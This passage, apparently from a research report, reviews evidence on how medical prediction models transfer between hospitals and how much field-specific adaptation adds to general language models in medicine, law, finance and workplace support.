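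D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural mismatch, in which the best model for the training data has to use a misleading clue. For example, a skin cancer model learned to rely on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks improved its predictions on the training data, but they would be missing if a doctor used the model before making a diagnosis. With underspecification, a sound model can score as well as a flawed one on the usual test, so the test can't be used to choose between them.

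D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, varying only the random starting point of the final stage of training. The models had similar AUCs on the standard test set of 3,712 images, but their AUCs varied significantly more on 287 images from a type of camera not used in training. Two of the models assigned similar risks to patients photographed with the four familiar types of camera but clearly different risks to patients photographed with the new type.

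Pairs of ordinary image classifiers disagreed on about 25 per cent of photographs like those they were trained on and 51 per cent of photographs from a collection gathered in a different way. Pretraining on a much larger set of images reduced these figures to 9 and 25 per cent. A hospital that has tested one version of a model therefore can't assume that the next version will behave the same way there, even if the vendor's test results for both are identical.

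### Sepsis alarms

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and quick treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical-record software, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals installed it.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and reported an AUC of 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The model raised alarms in 6,971 stays (18 per cent), but only 843 of those (12 per cent) involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67 per cent).

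According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. The move to Michigan can't account for the whole gap, because Epic and the Michigan researchers measured different things. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Predicting when doctors will notice sepsis is of little use to them, and the Michigan researchers instead used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis.

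The definition of sepsis affects a model's measured performance even at the site where the model was trained. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained model on 198,494 patient encounters using three common definitions and found that its performance varied substantially across them.

The first Epic model also did much better at some hospitals than at others. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) lists AUCs from outside tests ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, within one network of nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

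In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each customer can retrain on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. It predicted sepsis better than the first version at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. The model scores patients from 0 to 100, and Wong and colleagues set the alarm threshold at each site to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

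| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Score that triggers the alarm | Patients without sepsis who get an alarm | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

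MetroHealth had the least sepsis, yet a larger share of its alarms were correct than at Michigan because the model wrongly flagged far fewer patients there. If it had wrongly flagged patients as often as at Michigan, only about 6 per cent of MetroHealth's alarms would have been correct. The right cut-off score also varied widely between hospitals. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of Michigan's sepsis cases.

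The gaps between sites persisted after local retraining, so they are probably not all due to moving the model. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is easier to predict when patients arrive with it than when they develop it in hospital, and that the latter is more common at centres that treat the most complicated cases. Accuracy may therefore fall after a move because the new patients are harder to diagnose. Comparing the moved model with one trained locally would separate this explanation from the effect of the move itself, but they could not test the model's second version without retraining it.

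The new model also depends on how quickly a hospital completes blood counts. Without one, it can't give reliable scores in the first hour, so the study excluded 30 per cent of Michigan's sepsis cases, compared with 10 per cent of Emory's.

Some models do perform well at new sites. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested a model from Duke University's health system on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments in another system, Summa Health. The AUCs ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. Emergency departments may be a favourable setting, if Wong and colleagues are right about which cases are easier.

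### Models pretrained on broad medical records

Developers have recently begun to build medical models much as they build language models. They turn each patient's record into a sequence of events, such as a diagnosis, a drug or a test result, and train a model to predict the next event. The model then produces a numerical summary of each patient, which a hospital can use to train a simple classifier for any outcome it wants to predict. Developers hope these summaries will carry over to other hospitals better than a model trained for a single outcome.

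Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, using 122,251 hospital stays that involved intensive care at three American health systems. They trained models at each system and tested them at all three on 12 outcomes, such as death, low blood pressure and the need for a ventilator. They compared the pretrained models with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees.

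| Model | Average AUC at its own site | Average AUC at other sites | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.687 | 0.077 |
| LightGBM | 0.793 | 0.715 | 0.079 |
| Pretrained on patient records | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.025 |

Pretraining cut the loss by about two-thirds. But the comparison may favour the pretrained models, because Burkhart and colleagues appear to have trained the final classifier on each hospital's own records, which would give those models some local data that the moved LightGBM models lacked. A LightGBM model trained on site scored slightly higher (0.793) than a pretrained model brought in from elsewhere (0.785), so a hospital with plenty of data gained nothing on average by importing a pretrained model.

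Training one model on all three systems' combined records raised the average AUC only from 0.810 to 0.816. Burkhart and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is making records from other hospitals useful at a particular one. Privacy rules that stop hospitals from pooling records were a smaller obstacle, because a model trained by sharing weights instead of records did nearly as well as one trained on pooled data.

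Other studies disagree on whether a pretrained model can match a local one. *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* (Guo, Fries and colleagues, 2024) tested a model, pretrained on records from 2.57 million Stanford patients, at a children's hospital in Toronto and a hospital in Boston. Its AUC, averaged over eight outcomes, was 0.880 in Toronto and 0.828 in Boston, compared with 0.855 and 0.807 for conventional models trained on site. These differences were too small to rule out chance. After further pretraining on local records, the Stanford model reached 0.901 and 0.848, significantly better than the conventional models.

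Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, tested a different Stanford-trained model at Columbia University's medical centre in New York. Even with a classifier trained at Columbia, it consistently did worse than both the conventional models and the same kind of model pretrained there. This may be partly because the two centres record care differently. The average Columbia patient had entries on 118 days a year, compared with 29 for the average Stanford patient. Columbia also had almost four million patients' records for pretraining, which made its local model hard to beat. They tested only one moved model and didn't pretrain it further on Columbia's records, the step that improved performance for Guo and colleagues.

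A large enough pretrained model may partly make up for not having been pretrained on a site's own data. In *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025), a model pretrained outside Stanford predicted new diagnoses among Stanford patients better than a similar-sized model pretrained there, when both had only a few local examples. Only some of the outside model's medical codes matched Stanford's. A larger version of it did better still.

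Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, applied the Stanford model that Guo and colleagues had used, with its weights unchanged, at a hospital in Pavia, Italy. Using 81,371 admissions, they trained a local predictor on the model's patient summaries to estimate length of stay. The best version explained about 70 per cent of the variation overall, but only 33 per cent within rehabilitation and 16 per cent within oncology, where simple counts of each patient's medical codes did slightly better. The overall figure is probably high partly because rehabilitation patients stay 30 days on average and surgical patients fewer than four, so a model can score well by telling departments apart. Zech and colleagues found the same problem with differences between hospitals.

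A model can also give useful predictions with no local training. HealthFormer, described in *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (2026), predicted 74 kinds of health measurement for participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, with its weights frozen. The median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.52. Accuracy varied across the four outside groups its developers tested it on.

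### How much local data is enough

The first local data usually helps most. Suppose a shop is estimating a product's average weekly sales, and sales in a typical week are 40 units above or below that average. The error in the estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of weeks, so it is about 20 units after 4 weeks, 10 after 16 and 5 after 64.

Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, found this pattern in Amazon's sales forecasts. Forecasts for a product improved as its sales history grew, but with diminishing returns. Adding products to the same category made almost no difference, with a few exceptions. In Jones and Tonetti's terms, the weight α on a product's own data was high. But Amazon already had many products, and a small retailer might learn more from other firms' sales. Amazon's forecasts also improved over time independently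 of the amount of data, which Bajari and colleagues attribute to better models and technology.

In medicine, the amount of local data needed depends on the imported model's earlier training. Burkhart and colleagues found that a model built at the other two systems generally beat one trained on a small local sample. Locally trained models caught up at roughly 3,000 examples, though the number varied between hospitals. Jeanselme and colleagues likewise found that the advantage of pretrained models over conventional ones was largest with 100 labelled examples and often much smaller with 100,000. Rare diseases were an exception. For a type of leukaemia that affected fewer than 1 per cent of patients, the best conventional model scored 0.72 with the largest training set, while the best pretrained model scored 0.65.

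Guo and colleagues found that, after further pretraining on local records, the Stanford model needed only 128 labelled examples, fewer than 1 per cent of the hospital's total, to match a conventional model trained on the full set. This further pretraining also needed 60 to 90 per cent less patient data than building a similar model from scratch.

But 128 examples can take a long time to collect, because half of them must be patients who had the outcome. In Toronto, 2.8 per cent of admissions involved anaemia, so a hospital would need about 2,300 admissions to find 64 cases. Severely low sodium occurred in 0.24 per cent of admissions, so finding 64 cases would take about 26,000. The hospital also needs records for the further pretraining, but these don't have to be labelled.

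A hospital needs local cases to check a model as well as to retrain it. If a model catches 40 of the 50 sepsis cases in a trial, its measured detection rate is 80 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could be 11 percentage points higher or lower. If 2 per cent of patients have sepsis, even this rough check requires about 2,500 patients to find 50 cases.

### Configuring a program and retraining a model

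A database program can also go wrong at a new hospital if someone configures it badly. If a clinic enters drug doses in milligrams and the program expects micrograms, every dose will be wrong by a factor of a thousand. But a pharmacist, who knows the right answer in advance, can find the mistake with one test order. A false alarm from a sepsis model looks just like a correct one until the patient's condition becomes clear, and staff can only judge the model by comparing many alarms with the patients' outcomes.

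Some of the work of moving a model is ordinary configuration. The score that triggers an Epic alarm is a setting, though a hospital needs its own data to choose it well. Before Nicora and colleagues could use the Stanford model, they had to translate the Italian hospital's codes into the 26,249 that the model recognised. They matched 98 per cent of the diagnosis codes but only 36 per cent of the drug codes, so the model's input left out many of the drugs that patients were taking. A company moving its accounts to new software has to do the same kind of translation.

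Hospitals can share much of that work. In Burkhart and colleagues' study, clinical experts had already converted the records to a common format for intensive care. One hospital gains little from a common format that no other hospital uses, which supports Zeng and colleagues' view that the return to AI depends on what a firm's whole field has done. But a common format only ensures that a model can read the records. The models in Burkhart and colleagues' study still lost accuracy when moved, because hospitals that record a blood test in the same way may order it for different reasons.

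## How much specialised adaptation adds to general language models

Models trained on broad text have reduced the need to adapt AI to each field, but mainly where the relevant knowledge is public. In most recent tests the strongest general language models match or beat models trained specially for medicine, although some carefully engineered products for doctors and lawyers do better. General models still do badly when the answer exists only inside one organisation. On questions about one company's own software systems, five leading models averaged about 23 per cent without the relevant documents and 87 per cent with them.

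### Ways to adapt a model, from cheapest to dearest

Suppose an insurer wants a general language model to help its staff handle claims. The cheapest way to adapt the model is to write instructions, such as how long a reply should be and which cases need a supervisor, and add a few examples of good replies. The model processes this text with every request. The instructions supply the insurer's goals and standards, which the model could not learn from general training.

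Retrieval supplies the model with facts from the insurer's documents. Software splits the documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It converts the customer's question in the same way, finds the closest passages and adds them to the request. Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, but suppose they contained two, and the question was (0.9, 0.1), a passage on flood cover was (0.8, 0.2) and the canteen menu was (0.1, 0.9). Multiplying the question's list by each of the others, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives 0.74 for flood cover and 0.18 for the menu, so the model receives the flood cover passage. The insurer has to keep its documents accurate, because the model will usually rely on whatever the search returns.

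Tools give a model live records and exact calculation. The model writes a request in a fixed format, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. A claims assistant could look up a customer's policy or use a calculator this way. Language models are weak at calculation on their own. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) found that they scored only 0.44 out of 1 on average on a set of medical calculations without a calculator. Tools cost more than retrieval because someone has to connect the systems and decide what the model may read or change.

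Fine-tuning, unlike the cheaper methods, changes the model's weights. The training examples can be questions with good answers, or pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. Fine-tuning teaches the model habits that are hard to write down, such as how experienced staff calm an angry customer. It is a poor way to store facts that change, since each update requires more training. Some developers first continue the model's pretraining on a large amount of text from the field. This adds vocabulary and knowledge but can damage other abilities. The models in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) became much better at German medical tasks, but they began to mix languages and grew wordier.

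Training a specialised model from scratch gives the developer control over everything the model learns, but it is by far the most expensive approach. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) puts the training cost of OpenAI's GPT-3 at about $5 million and the computing cost of GPT-4 at an estimated $65 million.

This ranking covers only the cost of setting up a system, and heavy use can reverse it. Suppose instructions and retrieved passages add 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to each request, and the supplier charges $1 per million tokens. The extra text then costs 1 cent per request. If spending $5,000 on fine-tuning let the insurer remove that text, the fine-tuning would pay for itself after 500,000 requests.

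### Finance and medicine in 2023

Early in 2023 there was a good case for building a separate model for each field. The financial-data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion weights, on a mixture of financial and general text. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025), it far outperformed three general models of the time at judging the sentiment of financial text. On a task that combined finding names in a text with identifying the company each one referred to, it averaged 64.8, against 58.8 for the best of the three. It also kept its general abilities, scoring closer on general tests to BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, than to other models of its own size.

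However, those three rivals did not include ChatGPT or GPT-4. In May of that year, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) cited studies in which these general models beat fine-tuned ones on some language tasks. BloombergGPT's lead was over earlier general models, and a company that trains its own model from scratch has to repeat much of the expense to keep such a lead as general models improve.

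In medicine the reversal was quicker and clearer. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) reports that GPT-4, without specialised medical training, beat Med-PaLM 2, which Google had adapted for medical questions, by a large margin and with about a tenth as many model calls. On questions from the American medical licensing exam, GPT-4 made 27 per cent fewer errors than the best specialised system and was the first model to score above 90 per cent.

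The improvement came from a prompting method called Medprompt. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) describes its three parts. For each exam question, software finds similar solved questions and shows them to the model as examples. GPT-4 itself writes the step-by-step reasoning for those examples. The model then answers the question several times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and the software combines the results. These steps don't require a doctor and would also work for law or accounting. They do require a stock of solved questions, which are plentiful in medicine but not in many other fields.

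### Medical models against their general starting points

Warner and colleagues tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks in 2026. They ranked the models by win rate, a weighted average of how often each one did better than the others. On the 19 benchmarks with checkable answers, general models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic took four of the top five places, led by Gemini 3 Pro Preview with a win rate of 0.663. The best of the six medical models, Baichuan M3, came eighth.

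The ranking mixes the effect of medical training with differences in size and age. A better test compares each medical model with the general model that its developers started from:

| Medical model | General starting model | Win rate of medical model | Win rate of general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.378 | 0.321 |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 0.502 | 0.461 |
| AntAngelMed 100B | Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
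| Baichuan M2 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.552 | 0.500 |
| Baichuan M3 235B | Qwen3 235B | 0.598 | 0.603 |

Medical training helped in four of the five pairs, though the gains for AntAngelMed and Baichuan M2 are doubtful. Elsewhere in the same paper, AntAngelMed and its starting model score almost the same (0.489 and 0.487). Baichuan M2, unlike its starting model, reasons at length before it answers, which may account for part of its gain. Qwen3 30B, a newer general model of similar size, had also caught up with Baichuan M2 by the time of the test, at 0.559. Baichuan M3 did better than its starting model when the answers were open-ended (0.568 against 0.516).

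A specialised model therefore tends to fall behind as its starting model ages. *BRIDGE* (2025), which tested models on real clinical text, found that most medical versions did worse than general ones. It attributes this to outdated starting models and to training on journal articles, which read quite differently from patients' records. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* also found that most medical models did no better than several general ones. It cautions that the two groups differ in age, size and training, so the result can't show that medical fine-tuning is useless.

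Specialised training can also do harm. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared an eight-billion-weight model with its medically fine-tuned version. The medical version did worse on two tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about medical terms. Fine-tuning had made it rely too heavily on a few components that respond to jargon, without giving it new knowledge of those words. In medical imaging, *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that fine-tuned general models came close to or beat the best medical model on kinds of scan that were new to them, so pretraining on medical images did not reliably help with unfamiliar scans.

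The case for specialising is stronger when a model has to be small. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma beat much larger general models on medical images, and that the most computationally demanding model in the comparison needed 500 times as much computation as the smallest MedGemma. Continued pretraining on German medical text made models with seven billion weights competitive with a general model with 24 billion. A hospital that has to keep records on its own computers may care more about how well small models perform than about which model ranks highest.

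Running one's own model isn't always cheaper, though. In Warner and colleagues' tests, the best openly available general model cost more per question than the cheapest commercial ones because it generated more than five times as much text to reach its answers. Baichuan M3 was noticeably cheaper to run than the general model it was built from because its reasoning was shorter.

### Two opposite results for clinical assistants

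Doctors mostly use finished products, which combine a model with retrieval, chosen sources and a particular style of answer. OpenEvidence, one of the best known in the United States, answers clinical questions from the medical literature. Its maker says about 40 per cent of physicians use it.

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared two clinical AI tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found that the general models did better. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the paper in 2026. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026), the general models did better on all three evaluations, and on one of them the clinical tools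 did only about as well as the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, got the opposite result the same month. They took 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence in June 2026 and collected answers from OpenEvidence and three newer general models, all with web search switched on. They asked 149 American physicians to compare pairs of answers in their own specialty, without telling them which system wrote each answer. Each system's score is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

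| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

Physicians comparing OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5 rated OpenEvidence more accurate 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 more accurate 15 per cent of the time, and saw no difference in the remaining 40 per cent. OpenEvidence's biggest lead, 38.8 points, was on the quality of its sources. This is consistent with the view that the product offers carefully chosen literature and presentation more than medical knowledge that general models lack.

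Both results have weaknesses. OpenEvidence supplied the questions for Feng and colleagues' study and ran the survey. Only 149 of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the survey. The physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83 per cent of its comparisons. The general models also received little prompting. But OpenEvidence led by a smaller margin among physicians who had no account with it, and it also led on questions from HealthBench, a separate benchmark (+14.1 for accuracy).

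Vishwanath and colleagues took their questions from a version of ChatGPT for organisations. Twelve physicians at one institution scored each answer separately against fixed criteria, apparently without matching questions to specialties. In the journal's published *Peer Review File*, a referee objected that the design had fundamental flaws but allowed that the basic finding might be "directionally correct". Simon Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, reports that reviewers also worried that the test answers might have been in the general models' training data.

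In each study, the type of product that performed better was the one whose users had supplied the questions. Feng and colleagues suggest that doctors may ask the two kinds of tool different questions, and that a product tuned to one setting may not do well in another. If so, adaptation to a particular use matters more than adaptation to medicine as a whole. Neither study measured whether patients did better, and Spichak found no independent evaluation that had.

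### Statutes and financial documents

Legal research is a purer test of public knowledge, because every statute is public. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) asked three specialised tools 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the American states, such as whether a state lets unemployed people keep their benefits while they start a business. Attorneys at the US Department of Labor had compiled the answers, which takes a team more than six months each year.

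| System | Accuracy | Share of existing provisions found | Share of "yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |
| General model with ordinary retrieval | 66% | 81% | 57% |
| STARA | 83% | 87% | 76% |

Two commercial products from the largest legal publishers did worse than a general model with a plain search system. Answering "yes" to every question would have scored 50 per cent. Westlaw AI accepted only 300 characters of input, so Afane and colleagues had to cut most of the background from each question.

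STARA, a research tool from Stanford, did much better because its designers built it around the way statutes work. Before searching, it attaches to each provision the definitions, cross-references and parent sections that determine what the provision means. An ordinary retrieval system might find a sentence about "employers" but miss the definition, forty sections earlier, that excludes farms. STARA then uses a language model to judge every provision that passes a keyword filter. Domain expertise still mattered, even though the laws were public.

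Many of STARA's apparent errors turned out to be provisions that the government's attorneys had missed. Correcting the answer key raised STARA's accuracy to 92 per cent. Afane and colleagues corrected the key only for STARA's answers, so the fair comparison is the one in the table. Some of them had helped to build STARA. The general model in the table came from earlier work, so the study doesn't show how a current general model would perform. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that studies of legal AI appear slowly, cover different tasks and soon fall out of date.

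The evidence in finance is thinner. *Evaluating Sovereign Enterprise Language Models with Ontology-Guided Distillation and Contextuality Auditing* (Tuan, 2026) compared GPT-5 with an open model of 27 billion weights, fine-tuned to run on a firm's own computers, on 40 Vietnamese financial tasks. Both models received the same summary of relevant financial terms, and each used at least one target term in 36 of its 40 answers. Copying out the question would have scored 26, so the measure can hardly distinguish good answers from poor ones. The tie is compatible with a real difference of up to ten percentage points either way.

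### Public knowledge and private context

The tests so far concern what Zeng and colleagues would count as a domain's expertise. Much of this is in textbooks, journals and statutes, and a general language model has processed a great deal of it in training. But a model can't learn a firm's private context from public text, however large the model is. That context includes the firm's records, its unwritten rules and who has the authority to decide what.

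In *TILES*, Sriram, Nagrecha and Gao (2026) measured the difference that one firm's documents make by giving five models the same 42 tasks with and without them. The tasks came from the work of Tessera Labs, a company that helps large firms move to newer versions of the software that runs their finance, stock and orders. Sriram and colleagues sorted the tasks by where the answer could be found. In the version with documents, each model received the 25 passages from a curated collection that best matched the task. The accuracy without documents on the public tasks can be calculated from the averages they report.

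| Where the answer can be found | Tasks | Accuracy without documents | Gain from retrieval, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the client's systems | 14 | about 23% | 64.3 |
| In public documentation | 17 | about 63% | 18.1 |
| In the task itself | 11 | about 96% | 0.5 |

The tasks that already contained their answers served as a check on the grading. If the graders had simply preferred longer or better-documented answers, scores on these tasks would have risen too.

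The results for public documentation show that general models have absorbed public knowledge less completely than exam scores might suggest. In one task, models reviewed a program after an upgrade to business software from the German company SAP. The program wrote records to a table that the upgrade had made a read-only view, so the new records vanished without an error message. The models could explain the program correctly and still miss the problem until they received SAP's notes on the change. These notes are public but obscure enough that a model may not recall them.

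Access to documents mattered more than the choice of model. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five, reached 81.9 per cent with retrieval, while the strongest, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 65.9 per cent without it. Retrieval narrowed the gap between best and worst from 22 points to 8. The stronger models gained fewer points, but mostly because they started closer to a perfect score. Economic theory leaves open the possibility that better general models make specialised work less valuable. In this case, better models left less to gain from supplying public documentation, but no improvement in a model could have replaced the client's own records.

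Supplying the right documents also took work. On tasks about manufacturing data, retrieval lowered Opus 4.8's accuracy from 98.8 to 90.8 per cent, probably because it added irrelevant passages when the model already had the answer. An alternative system, which searched only one section of the collection, scored about 6 per cent on the SAP task because a broad finance document kept outranking the relevant notes. Moving the notes to a separate topic raised the score to about 72 per cent.

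Tessera sells this kind of system, built the benchmark and drew all the tasks from a single client. Because that client's data are confidential, no one else can repeat the test. The size of the gain is therefore weak evidence of how much other firms would gain. The pattern across the three kinds of task is more persuasive, because it's what one would expect if the models simply lacked the information.

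*Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* reports a similar result on a smaller scale. It compared three models at sorting patients' requests in a hospital's appointment system into the hospital's own categories. A model with 100 million weights, trained on the hospital's data, beat a general model and a medical model, each with far more weights. The task depended on administrative rules, such as which words mark a request for a repeat prescription, so knowledge of drugs helped little. But the two larger models received no examples from the hospital, and giving them a page of written rules might have closed much of the gap.

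Many firms have no help articles for an automated assistant to search. For contact centres in this position, *AI Knowledge Assist* (2025) proposes using a language model to turn past conversations between staff and customers into questions and answers. This can recover what staff routinely tell customers, but not rules that nobody mentions to a customer, such as how large a refund a team leader may approve.

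Private context is specific to a firm more than to an industry, so adapting a language model looks rather like moving off mainframes, where Bresnahan and Greenstein traced the cost to programs that each site had written for itself. To the extent that general models already contain a domain's public knowledge, the remaining work is closer to installing traditional IT than Zeng and colleagues' account implies. One difference is that a model can use the firm's documents without a programmer turning them into rules.

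### Workplace experiments with an adapted tool

Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a large American software company, most of them in the Philippines, as it introduced an AI assistant in 2020 and 2021. The assistant ran on GPT-3, which its maker had fine-tuned on the company's support conversations, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. The conversations were labelled by whether the agent had solved the problem and how quickly. The assistant suggested replies and linked to the company's internal technical documents, but agents could ignore it.

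Agents with the assistant solved 15 per cent more problems an hour, mainly because they finished chats faster and handled more at once. The least skilled and least experienced agents solved 30 per cent more, and assisted agents two months into the job did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience. The best agents gained little, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

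No group of agents used GPT-3 without the company's data, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from adaptation. Several details suggest that much of it did. The gain was largest for moderately rare problems, which individual agents seldom saw but which appeared often enough in the company's records for the assistant to learn from. Less skilled agents began to write more like skilled ones. When the assistant failed, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before it was introduced, so they had learned something that the company's best staff knew but that company training had not taught. The assistant had in effect collected some of the firm's unwritten knowledge and shared it among agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that the assistant may have less new knowledge to learn from if top agents follow its suggestions instead of working out new solutions.

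*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger four-week randomised trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in early 2024. The assistant used Alibaba's Qwen models, fine-tuned on service chats, order details and customer information from the company's platform. About half of 5,940 agents, all in their first year, had access to it. Agents with access identified customers' problems 7.9 per cent faster and finished chats 1.1 per cent faster than the others, and their customers' ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Their customers were just as likely to come back within three days with the same problem.

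These effects are for agents who had access to the tool, but they used its suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using it in every chat would have cut the time to identify a problem by 27.6 per cent and chat length by 4.1 per cent. Ratings fell for the best-rated fifth of agents and more of their customers had to come back, apparently because these agents spent longer away from each chat while handling several at once.

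Alibaba's model was newer and had plenty of company data, yet the gain was much smaller than at the software company. The nature of the agents' work explains at least part of the difference. Alibaba's chats were short and followed standard procedures, and agents already had a searchable library of approved replies. Identifying the problem took 36 seconds of an average chat of nearly eight minutes. Agents could spend much of the rest contacting the seller or waiting for approval of a refund, which an assistant that suggests wording can't give.

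### Writing, consulting and coding with general tools

Most other experiments gave people a general tool that had not been adapted to their employer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarise several early ones. ChatGPT helped people complete professional writing tasks faster, and AI assistance helped law students in an exam. Consultants with GPT-4 gave better answers to some consulting tasks but could do worse on tasks outside the model's competence. This risk applies particularly to general tools, because their fluent wrong answers look much like right ones and the tools don't show users where their competence ends. Lower-skilled people gained most in these experiments, as they did with the adapted assistants.

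Researchers have studied programmers most often. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises two trials in which coding assistants helped. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Their organisation, the AI evaluator METR (2026), later repeated the study with newer tools.

| Trial | Developers | Work | Effect of AI |
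|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot on a set task | Recruited for the trial | One program in JavaScript | 55.8% faster |
| Three large companies | 4,867 | Their usual work | 26% more productive, mainly junior staff |
| METR, early 2025 | 16 | Projects they had worked on for years | 19% more time |
| METR, late 2025, from the earlier trial | 10 | Their own projects | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
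| METR, late 2025, new recruits | 47 | Their own projects | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |

The largest gain came on a set task whose instructions contained everything a programmer needed. The gains were smallest, or negative, for developers who knew a large body of code well. They had years of private context about their projects, and having to check and correct an assistant that lacked it could slow them down. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) lists poor understanding of context among the reasons developers give for avoiding such tools, along with distrust and company policy.

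Newer tools probably help more than the table suggests. Between 30 and 50 per cent of developers in METR's later trial said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others refused to take part. The trial therefore missed the people and tasks with most to gain, and METR calls its estimates very weak evidence for the size of the improvement. It thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before.

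### From benchmark scores to value in a firm

A high benchmark score shows that a model can do a task when the question contains the necessary information or the answer is public. In Sriram and colleagues' experiment, the models scored 96 per cent on such tasks but 23 per cent on tasks that depended on the client's systems, so a firm that relied on the first score would greatly overestimate their performance on the second kind. Benchmarks are more useful for ruling a model out, because one that fails when given all the documents is unlikely to succeed in an office where some are missing.

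The grading can mislead too. Developers often use a language model as the judge because doctors and lawyers are expensive. Feng and colleagues had three general models make the same comparisons as their physicians. The models generally agreed with the physicians about the best system but often ranked the others differently. GPT-5.5 clearly favoured its own answers, and GPT-5.5's rankings correlated slightly negatively with the physicians' (−0.2).

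People who use the tools are not reliable judges either. The 16 developers in Becker and colleagues' trial expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent, but it had increased it by 19 per cent. At Alibaba, customers rated service more highly even though it solved their problems no more often. A firm that relied on staff surveys or customer ratings would have judged both a success.

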